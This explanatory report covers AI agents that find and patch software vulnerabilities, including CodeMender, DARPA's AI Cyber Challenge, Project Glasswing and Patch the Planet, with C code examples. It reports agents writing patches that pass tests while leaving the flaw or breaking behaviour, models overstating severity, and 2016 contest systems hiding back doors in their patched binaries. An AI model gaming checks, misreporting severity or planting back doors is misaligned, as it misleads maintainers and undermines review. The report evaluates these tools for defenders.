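Google also uses CodeMender preventively, rewriting code that has no known bug so that a whole class of mistakes does less harm. Google's example is libwebp, a widely used image compression library. In C, a pointer holds the address of some data but not its length, so the compiler can't tell when the program goes past the end. CodeMender annotated parts of libwebp with the missing lengths, and a compiler option called `-fbounds-safety` uses these annotations to insert bounds checks.

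The function below shows the idea. It should set `count` numbers to zero, but its loop runs once too often.

```c
void clear(int *__counted_by(count) values, int count) {
    for (int i = 0; i <= count; i++)
        values[i] = 0;
}
```

The annotation `__counted_by(count)` specifies how many numbers `values` points to, which lets the compiler insert a check. When the loop is about to write one number too many, the check stops the program before the write happens. The bug is still there, but an attacker can no longer use it to overwrite memory.

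Adding annotations to an existing library takes many small steps, because annotating one pointer often causes compiler errors where other code uses it. CodeMender had to resolve one such error for a pointer called `bit_depths`. It also corrected compilation errors and test failures that its own annotations had caused, and used a model to judge whether a changed function still did the same job. This work has no crashing input to rerun to confirm a fix. The compiler can check that the annotations are consistent, but the tests and the judging model have to show that libwebp still reads valid images correctly.

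Popa and Flynn claim that the annotations would have made CVE-2023-4863, a heap buffer overflow in libwebp, "unexploitable forever", along with most other buffer overflows in the annotated code. Attackers used that flaw in 2023 as part of an attack on iPhones that required no action from the victim.

CodeMender did not find or repair CVE-2023-4863, which was already public. Popa and Flynn claim that the annotations would have made it "unexploitable" had they been in place earlier, but they don't report running the old attack against an annotated build. Their reasoning is sound for a write that one of the new checks covers, since the program would stop before overwriting anything. "Unexploitable" here means that the attacker could not take control through the overflow, though a malicious image could still make the program stop.

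The protection is also narrower than "forever" suggests. It covers only the annotated parts of libwebp, in copies compiled with the option switched on. It does not prevent other memory errors, such as using memory after the program has released it. Even so, this kind of check can block overflows that nobody has discovered yet, which repairs of known bugs are not designed to do.

### Seventy-two fixes and no rejection count

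By October 2025, open-source projects had accepted 72 of CodeMender's security fixes into their code. Some of these projects had as many as 4.5 million lines. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, so the figure reflects the work of both the agent and its reviewers. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches the reviewers discarded or the maintainers turned down, so the success rate can't be calculated.

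Google has since made broader statements about results without adding those numbers. In Help Net Security's *Big tech companies step in to support the open source security ecosystem* (2026), the company said that CodeMender and Big Sleep, Google's bug-finding agent, had helped find and fix complex vulnerabilities in its own systems, including the Chrome browser. Its July 2026 announcement of patches in OSS-Fuzz gives no count of patches offered, accepted or rejected. So there is still no public figure for CodeMender's acceptance rate or for how many accepted patches later needed correction.

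### Patches inside private bug reports

*From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), the July announcement, explains why Google paired the agent with a fuzzer. AI agents that scan code produce many false alarms, and running the most capable models continuously over large repositories costs more than most projects can afford. OSS-Fuzz produces almost no false alarms because it reports only crashes it has observed. A crash in a harness may not be a vulnerability, but the maintainer at least knows the code misbehaved.

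OSS-Fuzz attaches patches to its vulnerability reports only for memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects. CodeMender writes the patch, and Google tests it in an isolated environment. The patched code must compile, no longer produce the crash, and still pass the project's functional tests. During the beta, Google engineers also review each patch. Google then sends the report and patch privately to the project's maintainers. Privacy matters because a patch shows an attacker where the flaw is.

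OSS-Fuzz has less authority than GitHub's agent, which edits a branch and opens a pull request. OSS-Fuzz sends a patch file, which changes nothing in the project's repository unless maintainers choose to apply it.

Projects already in OSS-Fuzz receive patches by default, but maintainers can opt out by changing their project's OSS-Fuzz configuration. Google also checks each project's contribution rules and withholds patches from projects that restrict AI-written code. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many maintainers have received AI patches that took more time to review than they saved.

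The review by Google's engineers is the step most likely to catch a patch that passes the tests but is wrong. In the 2024 experiment, a similar review removed 10 to 20% of the fixes that had passed. Kilian and Ingram call the review a temporary measure for the beta and don't say what will replace it. Without it, the maintainer could be the first person to read the patch. CodeMender is more capable than the 2024 pipeline, so fewer bad patches may get through its checks, but Google has not published a current figure.

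### The version for customers

On 21 July 2026, a week before the OSS-Fuzz announcement, Google released a public preview of CodeMender for its cloud customers, which Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. Developers can ask this version to scan a codebase or can import alerts from another scanner, so it doesn't need a fuzzer to find the bug first. It supports C, C++, Java, Python, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust and Ruby, and it looks for injection and other flaws as well as memory errors.

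To deal with false alarms, CodeMender builds the customer's code and attacks it with a proof of concept. If the attack succeeds, the developer can run the command `cm fix` to request a repair. Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs* sets out what happens next:

1. A model on Google's servers writes a patch.
2. CodeMender applies it to a copy of the code on the customer's machine.
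3. It runs the build command that the customer has configured, which should also run the unit tests.
4. It repeats the attack to see whether it still works.

These steps are weaker than the full list of research tools. The patch for `greet` that blocked only 100-letter names could pass all four. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* adds that a model judges whether the patch removes the root cause and preserves the program's behaviour. The model might well notice such a crude condition, but only by reading the code. The third step also depends on the customer's build command, which can't reveal a regression if it runs no tests.

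Google has had to correct the preview's own safeguards. CodeMender compiles code and runs attacks on the developer's machine, so a sandbox protects the rest of the machine by restricting what those programs can reach. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record that Google added a sandbox to the command-line tool on 4 August, switched off by default, and switched it on by default eight days later. An update on 2 September fixed one fault that could produce a wrong verdict on whether a flaw was real and another that could create empty folders before the user had agreed to any change.

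Google says its long-term aim is code that is "autonomously secured, validated, and patched before it ever hits production", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches*. The preview is much less autonomous. CodeMender writes its patch to the developer's local copy of the code and, by default, asks for confirmation before changing each file. According to Google Cloud, it doesn't push code to production, and a change enters the repository only after a developer has reviewed and approved it.

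How much developers review depends partly on the customer's settings. A developer can approve all file changes in advance with one option, or turn off confirmations permanently in a configuration file. Customers can also run CodeMender in an automated pipeline, where a company's own script could commit and merge any patch that passes the checks. No developer would have read the patch, although CodeMender itself would not have pushed anything to production.

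## DARPA's two contests: finding and fixing flaws with no person involved

By default, a CodeMender patch enters a project only after a developer approves it. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has run two contests in which systems found and fixed flaws without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, machines found flaws in compiled programs and installed their own repairs during play. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, systems built around language models searched and patched versions of real open-source projects for about 143 hours. The later systems worked on much larger and more realistic software, but they sent their patches to the organisers for scoring and never installed one in a live service.

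### 2016: machines that installed their own patches

The Cyber Grand Challenge used small network services written for the contest, with flaws planted in them. Contestants received only the binaries (the compiled machine instructions), so their systems had to find and repair flaws without the source code. People could build the systems but not help them during play. According to Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), a contestant's account of the qualifying round, the organisers disqualified any team found using human assistance.

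In the final, seven systems each defended the same services on their own servers for 96 rounds. Each system could attack its six rivals and replace any of its own binaries with a patched version. Nobody approved the replacements, so the systems had full write authority, though only over services that no real user depended on.

The organisers needed a way to score patches without human judges. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, point out that a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. A version of `greet` that refused every name, for example, could never overflow. The organisers therefore multiplied three numbers for each service in each round:

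score = availability × security × evaluation

- **Availability** ran from 0 to 1. It depended on how many functional tests the patched service passed and how much extra memory and time it used, whichever gave the worse result.
- **Security** was 2 if no rival's attack on the service worked and 1 if any did.
- **Evaluation** was 1 plus the fraction of rivals that the system had successfully attacked through that service.

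The people who wrote the services also wrote the functional tests. Each wrote a generator that could produce thousands of requests along with a check on the answer. The organisers ignored slowdowns of up to 5%, but beyond that the performance score fell quickly. The qualifying round had used a similar scale, on which a patch that doubled a program's running time scored zero.

Installing a patch also had drawbacks, because the service counted as unavailable for one round while rivals received a copy of the new binary to study. The table shows the effect on a team that attacked nobody and therefore always had an evaluation of 1.

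| State of the service | Points per round if a rival can break the original | Points per round if no rival can |
|---|---|---|
| Original left running | 1 | 2 |
| Patch being installed | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect patch in place | 2 | 2 |
| Patch in place with availability of one half | 1 | 1 |
| Patch in place that breaks the service | 0 | 0 |

A patch that cut availability to one half earned no more than leaving the service open to attack, and one that broke the service scored worse than being hacked. Even a perfect patch lost two points if no rival successfully attacked the service. Rivals successfully attacked only 20 of the 82 services in the final, so patching in advance usually lost points. Price and colleagues conclude that a team would have done better to patch only after a successful attack.

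Several systems handled this badly. One replaced a service after an attack and left the replacement in place even when the organisers' feedback showed zero availability. Its builders had, at the last minute, removed the code that responded to such feedback. Another system went back to the original binary whenever availability fell. But an unrelated service was overloading the same server, so the system sometimes withdrew patches that worked perfectly and restored the vulnerable version.

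The performance penalty also failed to produce the kind of patch the organisers wanted. They had hoped it would favour repairs to the specific flaw over general defences that only mask flaws, because general defences tend to use more memory and time. But the services were so small that one extra page of memory could wipe out the score. The organisers had padded the services with an unused document and a pointless calculation, and teams removed both to make room for general defences. Several teams also hid back doors in their patched binaries in case a rival copied them, though none did.

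Mayhem won, earning $2 million for the company that built it, ForAllSecure (Kerner, 2016, *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem*). According to fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because data took too long to reach it. An idle system could still earn two points a round for each working service that nobody broke. Brumley (2018), of ForAllSecure, says the builders had to learn, among other things, how to decide when not to install a patch.

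### 2025: real projects and a scoring system for patches

The AI Cyber Challenge moved from small binaries to the source code of real projects, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*, using the organisers' database and the code of all seven finalists. The group includes the organisers and members of the winning team and two other teams, so they know the contest well but are not independent of it.

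Each finalist had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes one approach to patching under these rules.

The systems received 53 challenge projects, each a version of an open-source project that OSS-Fuzz could build and test. Some required searching the whole codebase, as if the developers were about to publish a release. The others supplied a recent change to examine, as if someone had just merged a pull request. Five lacked fuzzing harnesses, so the organisers didn't score them. The remaining 48 contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on past vulnerabilities, so that a language model couldn't fix them by recalling the published fix.

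| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of concept that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether a static analysis alert is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle that links the submissions about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

For the first three, an immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. Patches earned the most of the three because they give developers a direct solution. A fully correct bundle could earn slightly more, because linking the evidence about a flaw saves developers the most triage work. A system could also score for a patch without finding its own proof of concept. The organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs of concept, which guards well against narrow repairs like the `greet` patch that blocked only 100-letter names.

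The organisers penalised wrong answers mildly, reducing a system's total on each challenge according to its accuracy there. The loss was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the accuracy.

Suppose a system submits only two patches on a challenge, both immediately. One is correct and earns 6 points. The other is wrong, which lowers the system's accuracy to 50% and its score to about 5.6. The wrong patch loses the system less than half a point, whereas a correct patch for another flaw would have added 6. On these numbers, a doubtful patch was worth submitting even with only a 6% chance of being right, though no maintainer would welcome patches that unreliable.

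The bundles made guessing riskier, because a wrong patch spoiled any bundle that contained it. A bad patch caused seven of the eight bundle failures. The accuracy penalty also affected the ranking. Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, had 63 scored patches, 20 of them correct. It lost 16.3 points to the accuracy penalty overall and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

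### How the finalists wrote and checked patches

In all seven systems, a language model received the crash report, searched the code and wrote a patch. The system then built the patched program and reran a proof of concept, and six systems also ran the project's tests. If anything failed, the model got the error and tried again. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) notes that the contest's functional tests gave the systems no further guidance about what the program was supposed to do.

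The systems differed in how they divided the work and what else they checked. The table compares those from Team Atlanta, which won, Trail of Bits, which came second, and Shellphish, a university team that came fifth.

| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Shellphish |
|---|---|---|---|
| What writes the patch | Eight agents of different designs | Four agents that each do one part of the job | An agent, plus a simpler patcher that prompts a model once |
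| Proofs of concept used in testing | One while drafting, then all known ones | Up to 15 for each sanitizer | Up to 20 for each flaw |
| Further measures | A model judges whether the patch addresses the cause | An agent studies failed attempts and suggests corrections | A model reviews the patch, then five minutes of fuzzing |
| When it submits | As soon as a patch is ready | As soon as a patch is ready | After at least an hour |
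| Correct patches | 31 of 37 | 19 of 24 | 11 of 11 |
| Points for patches | 171.0 | 100.9 | 54.3 |

Team Atlanta used several agents mainly so that one could succeed where another failed, and stopped when any of them produced a patch that passed. Testing against a single proof of concept kept each attempt fast, and a wider test before submission caught some incomplete repairs. Trail of Bits divided the work among an agent that looked for the cause, one that chose a strategy, one that wrote the code and one that reviewed failures. It avoided the most expensive reasoning models, expecting cheaper ones to be good enough if the tasks were small. Its whole run cost $39,600, compared with $103,300 for Team Atlanta's.

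Shellphish's perfect record suggests that fuzzing a patched program is worth the time, but 11 patches are too few to be sure. Zhang and colleagues think the mix of flaws that Shellphish happened to patch also helped. Caution alone doesn't explain the team's lower score, because the team had also set its language-model budget incorrectly.

Three other teams, including Theori, also tried patching suspected flaws that they couldn't trigger. Such patches are risky because there is no crash to test them against, so the teams limited how many they sent and delayed sending them. Zhang and colleagues found that most of Theori's wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges. They suspect the system was writing patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

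Systems could repair a flaw they had not triggered when the pattern was obvious. The organisers had planted the same kind of overflow in five places within one large function of shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy. Three systems recognised the repeated mistake and corrected every instance, even where they had no proof of concept.

Much of the difference in scores came from operational failures rather than patching ability. Wireshark's compiled test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space, which probably caused both Trail of Bits and Theori to stall partway through the contest. Another team's main scheduler ran out of memory, and its system never recovered. The team 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. With no operator to restart a machine or clear a disk, a small fault could last until the end. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable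 system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

### Fifty-four found and 43 patched

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Some successful patches were one line long, and one was more than 300 lines.

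There are two sets of published percentages for these results. DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70, which meant the systems had found 77% and patched 61%. The contest's administrator later reduced the total to 63 after a review, so the same counts became 86% and 68%. The second pair is right, because Zhang and colleagues list all 63 flaws individually. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified", but it is a share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

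At the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Models improved before the final, but the organisers also changed the rules, so the rise in these rates doesn't reflect technical progress alone. In the semifinal, a patch counted only if the system had first found its own proof of concept.

DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per "competition task" but does not define a task. A finished repair cost much more. Dividing each team's total spending by its number of correct patches gives about $3,300 per patch for Team Atlanta, which produced 31, and about $2,100 for Trail of Bits. These amounts overstate the cost of writing a patch because they include searching for flaws and everything else the systems did, but they are closer than $152 to what a project would pay to have an unattended system find and fix a flaw.

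The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of them (six in C projects and 12 in Java) and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues, working later from the contest database, counted 25 flaws and 12 patches. Neither source explains the difference. Many of the Java flaws on the longer list make a program run out of memory or stack space, which can take a service down but doesn't normally let an attacker run code.

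### Patches that passed every check and were still wrong

A system might fail to patch a flaw because its model made a mistake or because its disk was full, and the contest records often don't show which. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested two coding agents separately on the 63 planted flaws. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Team Atlanta's system. Both received the proof of concept and the crash report, so they didn't have to find the flaws. Each agent ran three times on each flaw, and two experts checked any patch that passed the automatic tests.

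Claude Code produced plausible patches for 53 flaws, but 20 of them were wrong. MultiRetrieval produced 57, of which 26 were wrong. The better contest systems had lower error rates, and the contest counted 16% of Team Atlanta's scored patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' as incorrect. Stricter checking may explain part of the gap, because experts read the agents' patches, whereas the contest's own scoring produced the other figures.

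Some wrong patches stopped the symptom without fixing the flaw. The following simplified code has a kind of flaw that appeared in the contest, but it isn't taken from any of the projects.

```c
/* Counts the records in a file. Each record starts with a byte
   giving its length, including that byte. A length of zero is
   an error: the function returns -1. */
int count_records(const unsigned char *data, int size) {
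    int pos = 0, count = 0;
    while (pos < size) {
        pos += data[pos];
        count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

If a record has a length of zero, `pos` never moves and the loop doesn't end. The correct patch adds `if (data[pos] == 0) return -1;` at the start of the loop. The agents often mistakenly added a fixed limit instead, such as `if (count == 10000) return -1;`. With that limit, the program stops and the project's tests pass if their files are short, but a valid file with 10,001 records produces an error.

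Infinite loops were hard for the contest systems too. An overflow comes with a report that lists the chain of function calls, but a program that never finishes gives much less indication of where to look. Of the seven Java flaws that neither the contest systems nor the two agents could patch, four were infinite loops.

Other patches changed what the program did. One prevented a crash in libavif, an image library, but gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colour. A patch to a Java library for unpacking archives dealt with malicious archives that place files outside the intended folder, but it rewrote the links inside every archive when it should only have checked where they led. A patch to systemd, which manages services on many Linux machines, introduced a memory leak by removing a call that released memory.

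The contest systems correctly patched 16 flaws that neither agent could fix, including some with misleading crash reports. They failed to fix nine that at least one agent could, often for reasons unrelated to the repair. For example, Team Atlanta's system ran out of time on one Wireshark flaw because building the program took most of its 30-minute limit.

### The same 63 flaws in 2026

In February 2026, members of the winning team repeated the test with newer models. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) compares ten combinations of four coding agents and five models. Each combination got three attempts per flaw and received the error message after a failed attempt. Reviewers then checked all 630 results by hand.

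| | Flaws patched correctly, of 63 | Share of passing patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 baseline | 33 (52%) | about 62% |
| Weakest 2026 combination | about 36 (57%) | about 60% |
| Best 2026 combination | about 45 (71%) | about 80% |

The improvement may be larger than it looks, because the baseline pools three runs while each 2026 combination ran only once. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues deliberately used a model whose training data ended before the contest. Team Atlanta reports no such check for the newer models, though the detailed challenge data was not yet public. The best combination patched about as many planted flaws as all seven contest systems together, but it started with the crashing input. Developers have since released more capable models, so these percentages are out of date.

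The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. Moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 clearly improved results, while different agents running the same model usually finished within a few patches of each other. GitHub's Copilot agent got better results with both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex than the agents made by those models' developers did.

Even with the best combination, about a fifth of the patches that passed were wrong. The reviewers sorted all 145 wrong patches by type, and some fit more than one type.

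| What was wrong | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom and left the cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Relied on an unsuitable function or type of data | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of defence | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

In the largest group, several agents added a necessary check but also made the function return early, which skipped work it should have done. The fourth group includes patches to Wireshark that limited a memory operation using the length stated in the packet, which an attacker can set to any value.

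### Choosing among several patches

Team Atlanta then tried to reduce the number of wrong patches by having several agents each write a patch for the same flaw. The patches that passed the automatic checks went to a selector, another coding agent running GPT-5.3 Codex. The team told the selector that these patches had passed but might still be wrong, and asked it to choose the one most likely to be right.

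The selector compares finished patches. If one agent fixes a faulty length calculation and another simply enlarges the buffer, seeing both makes it easier to recognise the second as a workaround. In the contest, by contrast, Team Atlanta's system stopped searching once one patch passed, so extra agents raised the chance of getting any patch at all.

The team tested groups of three to ten agents. On flaws where at least one candidate patch was wrong, the selected patches were correct more often than those of the group's best single agent at almost every group size, and equally often at the rest. Groups of three had the best average result. Larger groups cost more and didn't reliably do better.

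The method works only if at least one candidate patch is correct. If all the agents make the same mistake about a program, the selector can only choose among wrong patches. Many agents did make the same mistake about Wireshark's packet lengths. The selector also had no extra tests to help it choose.

### No maintainers, releases or users

The AI Cyber Challenge imitated the moments when a developer needs help, such as after a merge or before a release, but patches did not need a maintainer's approval. A maintainer might reject a correct 300-line patch because a shorter one would be easier to maintain, or because it conflicts with a planned redesign. The contest gave points for such patches anyway. Teams also did not have to explain their changes or maintain them later.

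No patch went through a release either. The 2016 contest penalised downtime and slow services, although it measured them with generated requests. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2025 scoring checked that a patched program still worked but had no separate penalty for making it slower. Users often depend on behaviour that no test covers, so a patch like the one that gave libavif the wrong edge colours could pass the tests and still lead to complaints after release.

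The organisers also made sure that the scored challenges came with working builds and harnesses, which many projects would have to prepare for themselves. They gave each system a budget of hundreds of dollars per challenge. Some planted flaws were unusually easy to repair, including a few artificial back doors marked with the word "flag" that the patch only had to delete.

After the final, Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest, worked with two security groups to report the real flaws privately to each project's maintainers. They withheld the details until a fix was released or, if none was, for the standard 90 days. In one case the maintainers had already found and patched the flaw. Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues report how many of the systems' patches for real flaws the maintainers accepted.

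## Project Glasswing and Patch the Planet: more findings than maintainers can fix

After the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers had at most 25 real flaws to report to maintainers. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began reporting thousands. Anthropic's Project Glasswing mostly sends reports and leaves the repairs to maintainers, who had patched about one in eight flaws by November. OpenAI's Patch the Planet sends security engineers who also write fixes, but it too has more confirmed flaws than patches.

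More computing power can find more flaws, but triage and repair still depend on people. If models multiply the findings and the number of maintainers stays the same, the list of known but unrepaired flaws grows. Keeping that list private gives limited protection, because anyone with a similar model can find the same flaws. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, writes that someone else would probably have found its flaws if his project hadn't asked for an AI scan. These pressures make it tempting to have the model write the fixes too, and then to stop waiting for a person to approve them.

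### What Anthropic scanned and who checked the findings

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from public release because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. These partners searched their own software, while Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the open-source scans had produced 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical.

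Most suspected flaws wait for one of six outside security firms to examine them. The firm reproduces the flaw, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner, so that users have time to update. It also sends some findings to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

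By May, the firms and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 of the findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a wider gap among published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first, so inflated ratings waste their time.

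Outsiders have limited ways to check these figures. In May, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. Anthropic has partly addressed this with a public ledger. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details, and reveals the details once the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the finding, but a match doesn't show that the flaw was real.

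### From 97 patches to 629

The first widely quoted count came from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post in which an Oracle engineer copied Anthropic's totals for 22 May. The latest totals come from Anthropic's own dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which runs to 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
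| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

"Patched" here means that the project has a fix, not that users have installed it. In its May update, Anthropic counted the more serious flaws separately and listed 75 of the 530 reported as patched.

Anthropic offered three explanations for the low numbers in May. Many reports were still early in the 90-day period, and a maintainer who has until August may reasonably wait for the next planned release. Some projects fix flaws without announcing them, so Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. Finally, maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

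The 90-day period for the May reports had run out by 20 August at the latest, so it could no longer explain the delay in November. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those 1,596 reports, which is very unlikely, they would cover only 39% of them. The share of genuine flaws that were patched could be somewhat higher, since some unchecked reports were presumably wrong. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company has since stopped counting many reports that duplicated its other findings. Still, maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, so they knew about most of the reported problems.

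Anthropic has its own backlog of findings to report. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of these had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report many real flaws. Garrity found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of fixes, with only 217 entries marked as fixed in the public ledger. Poireault (2026) also reported that number in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has linked 442 CVEs (entries in the standard public list of vulnerabilities) to Anthropic. The ledger withholds a finding's details until its disclosure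 period ends, which may account for some of the gap between 217 and 629. Both counts support VulnCheck's main point that far more flaws have been found than fixed.

Organisations that fix their own code have patched vulnerabilities faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a scanner that Anthropic sells to businesses, patched more than 2,100 in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic says this is largely because these organisations do the work themselves, whereas open-source fixes usually need volunteers and a coordinated disclosure. Claude Security puts each patch on a branch ready for review, and nothing ships without the customer's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*.

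The Glasswing partners' own results are harder to assess. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That number comes from a survey of some of the partners and doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed.

### Aardvark's four stages

OpenAI built patching into its scanner, Aardvark, from the start. It announced Aardvark in 2025 and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. The scanner uses a language model to read code, write tests and run tools, and doesn't rely on fuzzing. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes four stages. For example, a web application might contain the `greet` function, which copies a name into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length.

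1. **Analysis.** Aardvark reads the whole repository and writes a threat model, a description of what the software should protect and how it is meant to do so. Here the threat model might note that names arrive from strangers through a web form.
2. **Commit scanning.** It checks each new commit, or saved set of changes, against the repository and the threat model. When a customer first connects a repository, it also searches the project's history. It could flag the commit that added `greet`.
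3. **Validation.** It tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox. If the form cuts every name to 40 characters, the attack fails.
4. **Patching.** OpenAI's coding agent Codex writes a patch, which Aardvark scans and attaches to the finding. A person reviews it and can apply it with one click.

The threat model is the main difference between this design and a scanner that matches patterns. It gives Aardvark some basis for deciding whether unusual code is dangerous in this particular program. But Aardvark writes the threat model itself, so a mistaken assumption in it could affect every later stage.

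OpenAI reports that Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted vulnerabilities in a set of test repositories. That figure doesn't measure how many false alarms it raised or how many of its patches were correct. At launch, ten of the flaws it had found in open-source projects had received CVE numbers. Aardvark starts scans and writes patches on its own, but it can only propose changes.

### What Patch the Planet merged

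OpenAI launched Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026 as part of Daybreak, its wider cybersecurity programme. Its main partner is Trail of Bits, the security company that came second in the AI Cyber Challenge. This time the company's engineers direct the models and check the results.

In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the team first asks a project's maintainers what help they want. It then searches the code with Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, and reviews every security finding by hand before submitting it. During this review, the team reproduces the flaw, compares it with the project's documentation, removes duplicates and corrects the severity. It also writes patches in the form the project prefers, and the maintainers decide which ones to use.

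The work produced 64 pull requests and 51 public issues (problem reports) across 19 projects in the first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*. Maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests by the time of the announcement. These totals exclude additional reports sent privately.

Some of the 37 merges added features or improved a project's tests instead of repairing security flaws. A list published by Trail of Bits (2026) shows that maintainers wrote at least nine of the merged changes themselves, in response to the engineers' reports. Eight of those were fixes for aiohttp, a Python networking library, whose maintainers wrote and merged them within hours. The Go programming language project asked for issues without patches and had 18 open at the end of the week.

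The totals have since grown. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* counts 72 codebases and 2,055 reported issues. The programme has 679 patches. Maintainers have merged 472 of them, and 207 remain open. That leaves 1,376 confirmed issues with no patch yet. The merged and open patches add up to 679, so the published figures include no rejected patches and can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate. Some of the programme's patches later became the subject of a dispute.

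On these figures, merged patches cover 23% of Patch the Planet's issues, compared with 12% of Glasswing's reports. Engineers who check findings and write fixes probably account for some of the difference. However, the two rates are only roughly comparable, because Patch the Planet works with projects that asked for help and its issues include ordinary bugs.

### When a ready patch helps a maintainer

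A patch saves a maintainer the work of writing a fix but adds code to read. Checking a nearly correct patch is usually quicker than writing one from scratch, but if the patch rests on a misunderstanding of the project, the maintainer has to work out what is wrong with it and then write the fix anyway.

curl's experience with Anthropic shows both outcomes. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reported that the first Mythos scan of curl led to one confirmed vulnerability. According to Garrity, the scan had made five claims. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that projects can choose to join, and curl enrolled. On 5 November it received 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single email, many with suggested patches.

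| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

About 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the project had recently tightened. This helps explain why maintainers complain about the reports they receive even though Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real. That figure includes duplicates and flaws that a project won't fix because they fall outside its threat model.

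Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly what curl needed. More often, a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. The completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described. A system that applied its own patches without review could have added that vulnerability to curl.

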